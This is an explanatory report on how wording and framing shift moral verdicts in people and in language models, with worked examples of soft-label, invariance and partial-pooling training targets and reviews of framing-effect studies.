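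Simulated judges would be cheaper than human ones, but framing shifts their answers too much. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated 400 respondents for each of four news-style frames on subjects such as crime and health care. The frames moved real people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for respondents simulated by a Qwen model and 0.39 to 0.48 with improved personas. The pattern of simulated effects matched the human pattern well, with a correlation above 0.8, so simulation might help a developer choose which framings to test on people, but a model trained on the simulated shares would learn effects several times too large.

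Estimating a separate distribution for each framing also takes more judges than estimating a single soft label. Suppose a framing has no effect and people are evenly divided. With ten judges per framing, chance alone produces an average gap of about 18 percentage points between two framings. With 100 per framing, the average gap is still about 6 points. A flexible model could memorise these chance gaps as framing effects. The problem is smaller if the same change of wording, such as "save" for "kill", occurs across hundreds of cases, because the chance gaps tend to cancel out and the model can learn the average effect. Learning an effect specific to one case would still require many judges for that case.

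### Verdicts that survive reframing

A developer can also train a model to output a set of verdicts in place of probabilities. One natural rule keeps every verdict that enough people give under every framing:

S(x) = {y : p(y | x, f) ≥ τ for every f}

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. The model can learn this with a separate yes-or-no output for each verdict. The target is the same for every framing of a case, so a model that learns it perfectly gives the same set however the case is worded, without having to pick one side of a real disagreement.

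The threshold τ affects which options remain in the set. In the disease problem, the certain option received 72% under one wording and 22% under the other, while the gamble received 28% and 78%. Both options remain when τ is 0.20, only the gamble remains at 0.25, and neither remains at 0.30. A developer therefore has to justify the threshold and decide how the model should respond when the set is empty.

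Asking raters to mark every option that seems reasonable, instead of picking one, avoids part of this difficulty. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the marked options a response set and the single pick a forced choice. They model the forced choices as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of the sets that raters would endorse on careful consideration, E represents their errors, and F represents how they pick one option when they find several reasonable.

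This model can show whether moral framing changes which verdicts people find reasonable (their response sets) or only which of those verdicts they pick. Suppose 20% of people accept only "permissible", 20% accept only "wrong", and 60% find both reasonable. If 80% of the last group pick "permissible" after reading the "save" wording and 20% do so after the "kill" wording, then 68% of all people choose "permissible" under the "save" wording and 32% under the "kill" wording. The response sets are identical under both wordings, with 80% accepting each verdict. The framing has changed only which of two acceptable answers people picked, as Sher and McKenzie's account of incomplete preferences would predict.

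In a study that did not test framing, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text. The model chosen by the usual forced-choice comparison performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen with response sets, which record every answer a rater finds plausible. Pavlovic and colleagues recommend collecting such sets by asking yes or no about each option, because people who may tick several options on a list tend to stop at the first plausible one.

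A set can also contain probabilities, which is useful when a developer wants to pool framings but doesn't know how often users will write each wording. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, show that when the weights in a mixture are unknown, the set of all possible mixtures describes what is known. For the disease problem, the certain option's probability ranges from 0.22 to 0.72 across that set, and equal weighting gives 0.47.

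Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train a classifier directly on such sets of distributions. It has two outputs, one trained against the least favourable distribution in the set and the other against the most favourable, and it reports the range between them. This range can omit part of the original set. On the disease problem, optimally trained outputs would give the certain option probabilities of 0.50 and 0.22, leaving out the set's values above 0.50. A developer who wants the full range could instead train on one distribution per framing and have the model report the lowest and highest values.

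A set of verdicts is less misleading than a single probability when that probability would depend on an arbitrary mix of framings, when many judges find more than one verdict reasonable, or when there are too few judges to support a precise figure. The set is less informative when people disagree in the same proportions under every framing. If 75% say "permissible" and 25% say "wrong" whatever the wording, the answer "either verdict is defensible" omits that "permissible" is three times as common.

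### Objections to human verdicts as targets

The most basic objection is that a distribution of verdicts records what people say, which may not be right. If 70% of the judges approved of slavery, a perfectly trained model would give "permissible" a probability of 0.7. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their verdicts is the correct target. This is plausible for politeness, which depends largely on what people find polite, but few philosophers would say the same of moral permissibility. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) is more cautious and treats its human annotators' majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

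The best reply to the objection is to present the model's output as a prediction of how people would judge. The question "What share of people would call this wrong?" has a correct answer even if those people are mistaken, and the developer can train the model's own verdict on something else. The objection applies equally to majority labels, which come from the same votes.

Human labels also reflect carelessness and prejudice. Random answers flatten a distribution. If one person in ten ticks a box at random, a true split of 90 to 10 becomes 86 to 14. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish such errors from genuine variation between people. They cite a study of two datasets in which people judged chatbot answers. The judges disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error caused fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Attention checks can remove careless judges,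 and recruiting by quota can make the pool more representative.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) estimates the reliability of people who labeled moral values in social media posts, and the probable true label for each post. Statistical corrections of this kind assume each post has one true label, so they can misclassify a consistent moral minority as unreliable judges.

None of these steps removes framing effects, since careful and representative judges have them too. A frame-conditional target, which keeps a separate distribution of verdicts for each framing, deliberately preserves the effects, including any that are plain mistakes. Its defenders can answer that randomly assigning judges to framings at least measures the effects. A developer can average the separate distributions later, but can't recover them once they have been pooled into one label.

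The last objection is that the person who asks may get an arbitrary answer. If a model draws its verdict at random from a 60/40 distribution, someone who asks whether she wronged her sister may hear "yes" today and "no" tomorrow, for no reason connected with what she did. Chance can be a fair way to allocate a kidney between two patients with equal claims, because only one can have it, but that justification does not apply to judging whether somebody acted wrongly.

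However, a model trained on a distribution can report how people divide, or give one verdict with the main reasons against it, instead of sampling a verdict. Xu and colleagues compare this with a divided court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions. The woman would hear the same verdict each time she asked in the same words, and know how contested it was.

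## What the two objectives learn from the same labels

Suppose a developer has collected verdicts on two framings of the trolley case. She trains one model with an invariance objective and another with a frame-conditional target, which is a separate soft label for each framing. In this invented example, 80% of the people who read that turning the trolley saves five approve, compared with 40% of those who read that it kills one. Both framings are equally common, and for now there are enough judges that sampling error is negligible.

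### How much of the uncertainty comes from framing

Let X be the case, F the framing and Y the verdict of a randomly chosen judge. For a yes-or-no verdict, the entropy H runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 1 bit when people are evenly divided. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty for someone who knows the case but not which framing the judge read, and H(Y|X,F) is the uncertainty for someone who knows both. The mutual information I(Y;F|X) is the amount by which knowing the framing reduces the uncertainty. For a single case x it is

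I = Σ w(f) Σ p(y | x, f) log₂ [p(y | x, f) / p̄(y | x)]

where w(f) is the weight of each framing and p̄ the pooled share, as before. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts. The numerators add up to minus the average entropy within a framing. The denominators add up to the entropy of the pooled shares, because the weighted shares for each verdict sum to p̄. Rearranging gives

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,F) + I(Y;F|X)

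In the example, 60% of all judges approve, so H(Y|X) is 0.971 bits. The entropy is 0.722 bits among readers of the "save" text and 0.971 among readers of the "kill" text, where the split is 40 to 60 instead of 60 to 40. The average of these is 0.846, so

0.971 = 0.846 + 0.125

Framing accounts for 0.125 bits, or about 13% of the uncertainty in the pooled labels.

The same equation applies to a model's verdicts if the model's probabilities q replace the human shares. An invariance objective sets the last term to zero but does not constrain the other two, as the table shows for three perfectly trained models.

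| Target | Total | Within a framing | Due to framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate soft labels | 0.971 | 0.846 | 0.125 |
| Pooled soft label | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| One verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled soft label keeps the total by turning the framing effect into apparent disagreement.

The 0.125 bits are also the least that invariance costs in predictive accuracy. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, which is about combining financial models that disagree, restates a classical identity that applies here:

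Σ w(f) KL(p_f‖q) = I + KL(p̄‖q)

Here p_f is the human distribution under framing f, and q is the single distribution the model gives under every framing. Adding the average entropy of the human distributions, 0.846 bits, to both sides gives the model's average cross-entropy loss, 0.846 + 0.125 + KL(p̄‖q). An invariant model therefore reaches its lowest loss, 0.971 bits per verdict, when q = p̄, while a model that may answer each framing separately can reach 0.846.

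One could read the mutual information as a measure of how much a reader learns from the wording. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) interpret a similar term this way in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They generate several clarifications of a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", have a language model answer under each, and use the mutual information between answer and clarification to estimate how ambiguous the question was.

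Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, prove that this estimate can go wrong in both directions. The estimate is above zero if two clarifications mean the same thing but the model answers them differently, and zero if they mean different things but the model answers them the same way. With framing, the 0.125 bits could similarly come from readers who recoil at the word "kill" or from readers who infer something relevant from it. Nahum and colleagues therefore ignore the answers and count the distinct interpretations of a question, a method that identified ambiguous questions slightly better. For framing, a developer could ask judges what facts they inferred from the text, much as Leong and colleagues did with the basketball player's record.

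### One set of labels, several invariant answers

Invariance requires the model to give the same answer under both framings but doesn't specify which answer. Suppose a model initially reproduces the human shares, 80% and 40%, and a developer then removes the difference completely. The table shows the model's final answer under different methods and its average loss in predicting the judges' verdicts.

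| Source of the shared answer | Approval under both framings | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average KL(p_f‖q) | 60% | 0.971 |
| Lowest average KL(q‖p_f) | 62% | 0.972 |
| Judges whom framing would not sway | 67% | 0.985 |
| "Save" text as the reference | 80% | 1.122 |
| "Kill" text as the reference | 40% | 1.088 |
| Majority verdict as a hard label | 100% | unlimited |

A model that gave each verdict a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit. Using either framing's answer for both framings therefore predicts the judges as a whole worse than assigning one half to every verdict.

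The first row is the ordinary average. In Vecer's identity, only KL(p̄‖q) depends on the model's answer, and it is lowest when q equals p̄. The second row reverses the order of the two distributions, and the best q is then the normalised geometric mean:

q(y) ∝ Π p_f(y)^w(f)

For "permissible" this gives √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566, and for "wrong" √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346. Dividing 0.566 by their sum gives 62%.

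The two means are close here but can differ widely when one framing produces near-unanimity. If 99% approved under "save" and 40% under "kill", the ordinary average would be about 70% and the geometric mean 89%. If everyone approved under "save", the geometric mean would be 100% even with 40% under "kill", because KL(q‖p_f) is infinite when q gives any probability to a verdict that nobody chose under framing f.

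Papers use the usual names for the two directions inconsistently. Singh and colleagues call the divergence "forward" when the human distribution comes first, while *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it "forward" when the distribution being fitted comes first. A developer therefore needs to check the formula to know which direction a paper means.

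A method that appears to average the framings may not end at 60%. In one kind of consistency training, the model's distribution under each wording serves as a target for the others. Hejabi and colleagues prove that this pulls every wording toward the ordinary average if the targets are treated as fixed. But the targets also change as the model learns. If training could adjust the log odds of approval under each framing independently, in small steps, the two log odds would move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their average would stay the same, and the model would end at 62%. In a real network the framings share weights, so the model could end elsewhere.

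Using the majority label turns 60% into 100%, or into 0% if fewer than a quarter of the verdicts come from readers of the "save" text. This assumes the developer pools all the verdicts before counting, because one vote per framing would produce a tie.

With a reference prompt, the result also depends on how the developer gets the model's reply to the clean text. If the developer samples replies, as in the version of bias-augmented consistency training that Africa and Mani tested, 80% would approve if the clean text is the "save" version, and 40% if it is the "kill" version. If the developer always took the most probable reply instead, those figures would be 100% and 0%.

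The remaining row comes from economics. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that depend on seemingly arbitrary features, such as whether a company enrols its employees in a pension plan by default. They try to recover the preferences of people who would choose the same way under either framing, even though each person sees only one. Applied to the trolley, their argument runs as follows:

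1. Assign judges to framings at random, so that the two groups are alike.
2. Assume that "save" never makes anyone less favourable than "kill" would.
3. The 40% who approve under "kill" would then also approve under "save".
4. The 20% who disapprove under "save" would also disapprove under "kill".
5. The other 40% would change their verdict with the framing.

Of the 60% who are consistent, two-thirds approve. Without the assumption in step 2, the share of consistent people who approve could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. Goldin and Reck also assume that consistent choices reveal what people really prefer, which is false if people make the same mistake under both framings. A developer also cannot extend the 67% to everyone without further assumptions, because the consistent people may differ from the rest. In the pension data, they did differ, as employees' sensitivity to the default was related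 to whether they wanted to enrol.

### When pooling predicts people better

With unlimited judges, separate soft labels for each framing predict human verdicts better than a pooled label whenever framing has any effect. With few judges, the pooled label can predict better, because each separate label is estimated from only half of the data.

Suppose n people judge each framing and the developer uses their shares to estimate the true ones. The variance of an estimated share is p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.16/n for the "save" text and 0.24/n for the "kill" text. Separate estimates have no systematic error, so their mean squared error, averaged over the two framings, is

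0.2/n

The pooled estimate is the average of the two shares. Its variance is (0.16/n + 0.24/n)/4, or 0.1/n. But it aims at 60% when the true shares are 80% and 40%, so it is off by 0.2 each time, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. Its mean squared error is

0.1/n + 0.04

Separate estimates are better when 0.1/n is less than 0.04, that is, when n is more than 2.5. Pooling is therefore better only when each framing has one or two labels.

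For any two equally common framings, let v be the average of p(1 − p) and δ half the gap between the true shares. Separating wins when

n > v/(2δ²)

Smaller framing effects require many more judges. If the true shares were 55% and 45%, v would be 0.2475 and δ 0.05, and separating would need about 50 labels per framing. With 16 labels per framing, half the average number of judgments for the Reddit dilemmas, separating would be worthwhile on an evenly divided dilemma if the gap exceeded about 17 percentage points.

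These thresholds apply to one case on its own, and a model that trains on hundreds of cases may need fewer labels for each.

### Partial pooling

The developer doesn't have to choose between full pooling and none. In partial pooling, she moves each framing's share part of the way toward the pooled share. If p̂_f is the estimated share under framing f and m the average of the two estimates, the new estimate is

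m + c(p̂_f − m)

With c = 1 the estimates stay separate, and with c = 0 they merge. In the trolley example, the mean squared error is

0.1/n + c² × 0.1/n + (1 − c)² × 0.04

The first term is the error in overall approval, the second is the chance error in the remaining gap, and the third is the bias from shrinking the gap. The total is lowest at c = n/(n + 2.5). With ten judges per framing, c is 0.8. If eight of ten approve under "save" and four of ten approve under "kill", the best estimates are 76% and 44%.

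The table compares the three methods by their typical error (the root of the mean squared error), in percentage points.

| Labels per framing | True shares 80% and 40%: separate / pooled / partial | True shares 55% and 45%: separate / pooled / partial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 / 37.4 / 35.9 | 49.7 / 35.5 / 35.5 |
| 3 | 25.8 / 27.1 / 22.7 | 28.7 / 20.9 / 20.9 |
| 10 | 14.1 / 22.4 / 13.4 | 15.7 / 12.2 / 12.0 |
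| 50 | 6.3 / 20.5 / 6.2 | 7.0 / 7.1 / 6.1 |

Partial pooling is never worse than either extreme if c is right. Its advantage over separate estimates is largest when framing matters little. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008) likewise observe, in *Why we (usually) don’t have to worry about multiple comparisons*, that partial pooling helps most when groups differ little.

The right c depends on the size of the true gap, which the developer is trying to find out. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) addresses the same problem for economists who combine results from several countries or sites. It shows that the best weight on a group's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + v_s), where τ² measures how widely the true values vary around a known centre and v_s is the sampling variance of that estimate. In the trolley example, the weight would be n/(n + 5) if the centre were known. It rises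 to n/(n + 2.5) because the centre is estimated from the same two groups.

A developer with many cases can estimate τ² by squaring half the observed gap in each case, averaging the results, and subtracting what chance alone would produce. The resulting c works well on average but can be wrong for a particular case. Fairall and Glinnan show that pooling does harm when a group's true value is far from the centre and its own estimate is already precise. If "kill" usually lowers approval by two points but by 40 in the trolley case, a weight based on the other cases would remove most of a real effect.

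The estimates can also move apart. If "kill" lowers approval by about 30 points in most cases, the developer can shrink each case's gap toward 30 points instead of toward zero. A case where two of three judges happened to approve under each framing would then get a sizeable estimated framing effect, even though its own labels show no difference.

A consistency penalty can itself be a form of partial pooling. Suppose a model fits separate labels with the loss

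(q₁ − p̂₁)² + (q₂ − p̂₂)² + α(q₁ − q₂)²

If the model can set its two answers freely, the best answers have the same average as p̂₁ and p̂₂, but the gap between them shrinks to 1/(1 + 2α) of its original size. At α = 0 the answers match the frame-conditional targets, and as α grows they approach the pooled soft label, so the two objectives are opposite ends of one scale. In the trolley example, α = 10 would reduce the 40-point gap to about two points.

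In this example, the α that best predicts human verdicts is 1.25/n, which falls toward zero as labels accumulate. Partial pooling corrects for having too few judges, and with enough judges it restores the whole framing effect. A developer who wants a strong penalty regardless of the number of judges needs a reason other than predicting their verdicts.

### Which quantity to predict

All of these error calculations measure how far predictions are from the human share under each framing. Defenders of invariance deny that this share is the right quantity to predict, and choosing a different one changes the result.

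Suppose that the correct answer is the same share t under both framings, and that the 80% and 40% are distorted measurements of it. The mean squared errors are then

- separate estimates: 0.2/n + 0.04 + (t − 0.6)²
- pooled estimate: 0.1/n + (t − 0.6)²

The 0.04 penalty now applies to separating instead of pooling, and pooling is better for every n and every t. Which method is better for the same labels therefore depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

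The pooled answer can still be wrong. If turning the trolley is permissible, t is 1, and the pooled estimate stays 40 points too low however many people the developer asks. The majority label would be correct in that case, but 100 points too high if turning the trolley is impermissible.

Singh and colleagues defend soft labels for cases where annotators "legitimately disagree", but the question here is whether people who read different wordings legitimately disagree.

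Goldin and Reck explicitly make the corresponding assumption that a feature of a choice is a frame only if people's real preferences don't depend on it. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season gives her a reason to choose differently. But the choice data would look the same if the season were an arbitrary influence. Similarly, the 80% and 40% figures could arise because the word "kill" distorted readers' judgment or because the word "save" led them to overlook a moral consideration.

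## How far framing moves the verdicts of people and of models

The hypothetical trolley labels differed by 40 percentage points between the two framings. In published experiments on people, the average gap is about 20 points, and perhaps only about 10 after allowing for unpublished results. Language models change their verdicts too, but researchers usually report a flip rate, the share of individual verdicts that change with the framing, instead of comparing averages. Some verdicts change even when a model rereads identical text, so we need to know this noise floor before we can learn anything about framing from a flip rate.

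### The average effect in people

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment described the same options either by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones. The researchers expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When different people read the two framings, the average d was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

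Under a standard conversion, a d of 0.50 means that about 61% of people choose an option under one framing and 39% under the other, if opinion is evenly divided overall. Tversky and Kahneman's original result, the best-known framing effect, was 72% against 22%, which corresponds to a d of about 1.2, more than twice the average.

Even the average is probably too high. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with small effects, and many results clustered just at the threshold of statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that weak results often go unpublished. To correct for this, the researchers used trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies fall evenly on both sides of the average. After the method added 93 results, d fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a framing effect of about 10 percentage points. Trim and fill assumes that missing studies explain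 the imbalance. If small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as stronger wording, the corrected estimate is too low.

Of the 243 effect sizes, 85% came from the original disease problem (116) or from versions of it with a different catastrophe or different numbers (91). The average is therefore weak evidence of how framing affects a verdict on, say, a family quarrel. The effect was somewhat weaker in scenarios other than the original disease problem (0.46, compared with 0.55). It did not differ significantly between students and other people, or between scenarios with and without deaths.

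Framing hardly changes some moral verdicts. When Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of their dilemmas, order affected people's answers in a series that contained only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. In studies that Demaree-Cotton reviewed, changing the order shifted verdicts on turning the trolley by 16 to 36 points, but made no detectable difference to verdicts on pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. She suggests that framing matters less where people hold strong views, though she found little research on everyday moral issues.

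### What a gap between groups can hide

Demaree-Cotton's estimate that about 80% of verdicts would survive reframing comes from differences between groups. Her main example is a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man called Nick lies about a defect to sell his car to Kathy. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first.

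She takes the difference, 22%, as the chance that the order determined a person's verdict, which leaves 78% of verdicts unaffected. The same calculation for the other statistically significant effects in her review leaves between 60% and 96% of verdicts unaffected, with an average of 80%. Most of these effects came from order rather than wording. The average would have been higher if she had included the comparisons that found no effect.

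McDonald and colleagues report an uncorrected average framing effect of about 22 percentage points, close to Demaree-Cotton's figure of about 20, and their corrected average is only about half of hers. These averages give little support to their claim that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. Their better argument is about what a gap between groups can show about individuals.

In the car experiment, suppose that reading about the friend first would change a share *a* of people from "worse" to "not worse", and a share *b* in the opposite direction. The experiment shows only that

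a − b = 0.22

The share of people whose verdict depends on the order is a + b. Since 12% of people said "not worse" when they read about the stranger first, b is at most 0.12, so a + b lies between 0.22 and 0.46. Between 54% and 78% of verdicts would therefore be the same in either order. Demaree-Cotton's figure is the top of this range because she assumes b is zero.

The same change in wording can move people's verdicts in opposite directions. Her review includes an experiment about saving a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people who were not philosophers, 19% called this obligatory when the person with the gun was "you", and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In a study that mixed the two groups equally, the averages would have been 27.5% and 31%, a difference of less than four points, even though each group shifted by about 30 points.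 Averages can hide opposite shifts like these whether or not the change from "you" to "Jim" counts as framing.

Testing whether individuals change their verdicts requires giving the same people both framings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They say that all earlier work on moral framing compared different people, but McDonald and colleagues (2021) counted 19 articles with data on the same people under both framings. The average d in those articles was 0.67, which can't be compared with 0.50 because it was calculated by dividing by the spread of individual changes instead of the spread of answers.

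A person tested twice may remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent, or she may change her answer for reasons unrelated to the framing. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) measured how much judgments change when the framing stays the same. In the study, 288 people judged six dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and judged them again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed.

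On average, 14% of verdicts moved from one side of the scale to the other, from 8% in the case of killing a patient for his organs to 20% in the case of diverting poisonous gas. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, so the reversals did not come from a small group of erratic people.

Most of these people had not reconsidered their positions. When 241 of them judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had already changed a verdict were more likely than others to change again. People who said they had changed their minds after thought or discussion made less than a fifth of the reversals. If a researcher gave people the "save" text one week and the "kill" text the next, and 20% of verdicts reversed, ordinary instability could explain most of the reversals.

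### Whether people stand by conflicting verdicts

People who give different verdicts under two framings may change one of those verdicts when they notice the conflict. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later rated them again. In the second round, one group saw the cases separately, another saw each pair on one screen, and a third also saw their own earlier ratings alongside each pair and had to say whether those ratings were consistent.

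The researchers counted any difference between two paired ratings as an inconsistency, and 62% of pairs were inconsistent in the first round. They also added up the differences across the five pairs to give each person an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. The percentages in the table refer to pairs that were inconsistent in the first round.

| Second round | Average score, first → second round | Fully resolved | Unchanged |
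|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | 5.11 → 3.68 | 38% | 37% |
| Pairs on one screen | 5.10 → 2.98 | 52% | 25% |
| Pairs with a consistency question | 5.26 → 2.82 | 51% | 29% |

Across all groups, people fully resolved 46% of the inconsistencies and left 30% unchanged. Some of the resolved ones would have disappeared by chance, as when someone rates two cases 4 and 5 and then happens to rate both 4. But chance would also create differences in pairs that had matched before. The total inconsistency score includes those new differences, and it fell in every group, so people became more consistent.

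Seeing the cases together helped significantly more than seeing them separately. Asking the consistency question helped further, but the added improvement was not statistically significant. Many of the conflicts were also mild, since an average score of about 5 means paired ratings differed by about one step. The results therefore don't show how often people keep two opposite verdicts after comparing the cases.

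People may keep conflicting verdicts partly because they don't notice the conflict. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that participants recognised inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*). But in *Fallible but improvable*, some people acknowledged an inconsistency and kept it, while others removed one without acknowledging it. Expertise doesn't seem to help, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other people's.

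Seeing two cases together does not automatically make a verdict more accurate. *Moral preference reversals*, by Rebekah Sager and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people. Participants rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few when they judged the acts separately, but reversed that ranking when they judged them side by side. The two acts differ morally, so this is not strictly a framing effect. But it shows that comparison can change which features people weigh, perhaps by making the number of lives saved easier to evaluate.

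These findings mean that if a developer has each person label only one version, the labels will contain conflicts that many of those people would remove on a second look. A second round of verdicts would show which conflicts they keep.

### Everyday dilemmas rewritten for models

Models can judge thousands of rewritten cases without remembering the earlier versions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a Gemini model rewrite them. Four models that newer systems have since overtaken (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged the originals and the rewrites. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

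Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Viewpoint changes retold the story in the first or third person, without the forum's special language. Persuasion cues added a line, such as a claim that most people supported the narrator, so they changed the information as well as the framing. The first column of figures gives the share of original posts on which the same model gave differing verdicts across three readings, and the other columns give flip rates.

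| Model | Three readings not unanimous | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits, 7.5%, falls within the noise floor of 4–13%, but the two figures measure different things. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three readings don't all agree, while the 7.5% is the share on which one reading of the edited text differs from the majority verdict on the original. If a model gave its usual verdict 95% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time, three readings would fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a fourth would differ from the majority of the first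 three only about 6% of the time.

When two verdicts compete, the second rate is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first. The comparable noise floor is therefore about 3–6% on average, and 1–3% for GPT-4.1. Surface edits changed verdicts somewhat more often than noise alone would in three of the four models. For DeepSeek, noise could explain the whole rate. Some of the excess may be justified, because a deleted sentence can contain a relevant fact.

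Viewpoint changes flipped clearly more verdicts than noise did, but the label is misleading because most of the effect appeared without any change of grammatical person. The original posts were already in the first person, and retelling them in the first person still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person. The first-person version dropped the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?", and either change could have contributed, as could the rewriting itself. Both retellings moved verdicts from blaming one party toward blaming everyone or no one.

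A flip rate also differs from the gap between group averages that psychologists measure in people, because it counts changes in both directions, while opposite changes cancel out in a gap. The persuasion cues flipped about 11% of verdicts, but the one with the largest effect on blame, a line saying that others thought the narrator was wrong, raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by just 4.3 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so their results don't show whether the models were more sensitive than people.

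A verdict can flip without changing whether the narrator is at fault. For example, a move from "the narrator" to "everyone" still leaves some blame with the narrator. Across all the edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was at fault, ranging from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for Qwen.

Flips were most common where a model's verdicts already varied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled repeated verdicts on 200 posts and scored their spread from 0 to 1. Their statistical model predicts that 15–25% of verdicts flip at a spread of 0.05 and 35–55% at a spread of 0.4. Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were less stable than those that blamed only the other party.

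### Changing the format of the answer

The same researchers also kept the dilemma the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. This affects every attempt to measure framing, though it doesn't change how the case itself is framed. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. Giving the model the dilemma with no instructions changed 55%.

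Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than any change to the story, but their samples don't quite support this comparison. They measured the format effects on 100 original posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1 gave each of four verdicts equally often. In the full dataset, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were the most stable, so the 100 posts included a larger share of cases that flip easily. Even so, in a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten texts, 40.5% of verdicts blaming only the other party changed under at least one format.

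The 55% figure also depends on how the replies were classified. Without instructions, the models wrote ordinary advice, and another model decided which verdict it implied. Two people who did the same task agreed on only 66% of the replies, so some of the apparent flips must come from classification. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply put any blame on the narrator. But the models did behave differently without instructions. They gave no verdict in 21% of cases, and the share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%.

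Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the larger sample. Long reasoning did not indicate a stable verdict, because the models rechecked their conclusions most often on the cases where their verdicts varied most.

### Framing compared with ordinary paraphrase

Hwang and colleagues list the Reddit study among those that mix framing with differences in the facts. Their FRAGILE benchmark, with 24,070 base scenarios, is meant to isolate framing. Its headline result is that 28.6% of decisions flipped. When the researchers paraphrased the text without trying to frame it, about 18% of decisions flipped, averaged over the three main models and three kinds of framing, so nearly two-thirds of the headline rate could occur without deliberate framing.

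The next table covers only the benchmark's moral dilemmas and averages the results for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. A large shift is a flip in which an option's probability changed by at least 15 percentage points.

| Framing | Flips, framed text | Flips, paraphrase | Large shifts, framed text | Large shifts, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 38.0% | 13.3% | 32.8% | 7.1% |
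| Time horizon | 15.8% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Vividness | 11.7% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 3.5% |

Appealing to particular values flipped nearly three times as many moral decisions as paraphrase did. Vivid wording flipped about as many as paraphrase, but its flips were more often large. Stressing short-term or long-term effects made little difference on average, flipping more decisions than paraphrase in Qwen but fewer in Llama and Mistral. It had the strongest effect in medical triage, where it changed between 55% and 79% of decisions. Urgency is often relevant to which patient should go first, so some of those changes may be reasonable.

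These flip rates are closer to a measure of deliberate steering than of ordinary variation in wording, because Hwang and colleagues first found which option a model preferred and then framed the text in favour of the other. A user's own description might just as easily favour the option the model already preferred, and the verdict would then probably stay the same. The paraphrases favoured neither option, so comparing them with the framed versions shows how much slanting the text adds to the effect of rewording it.

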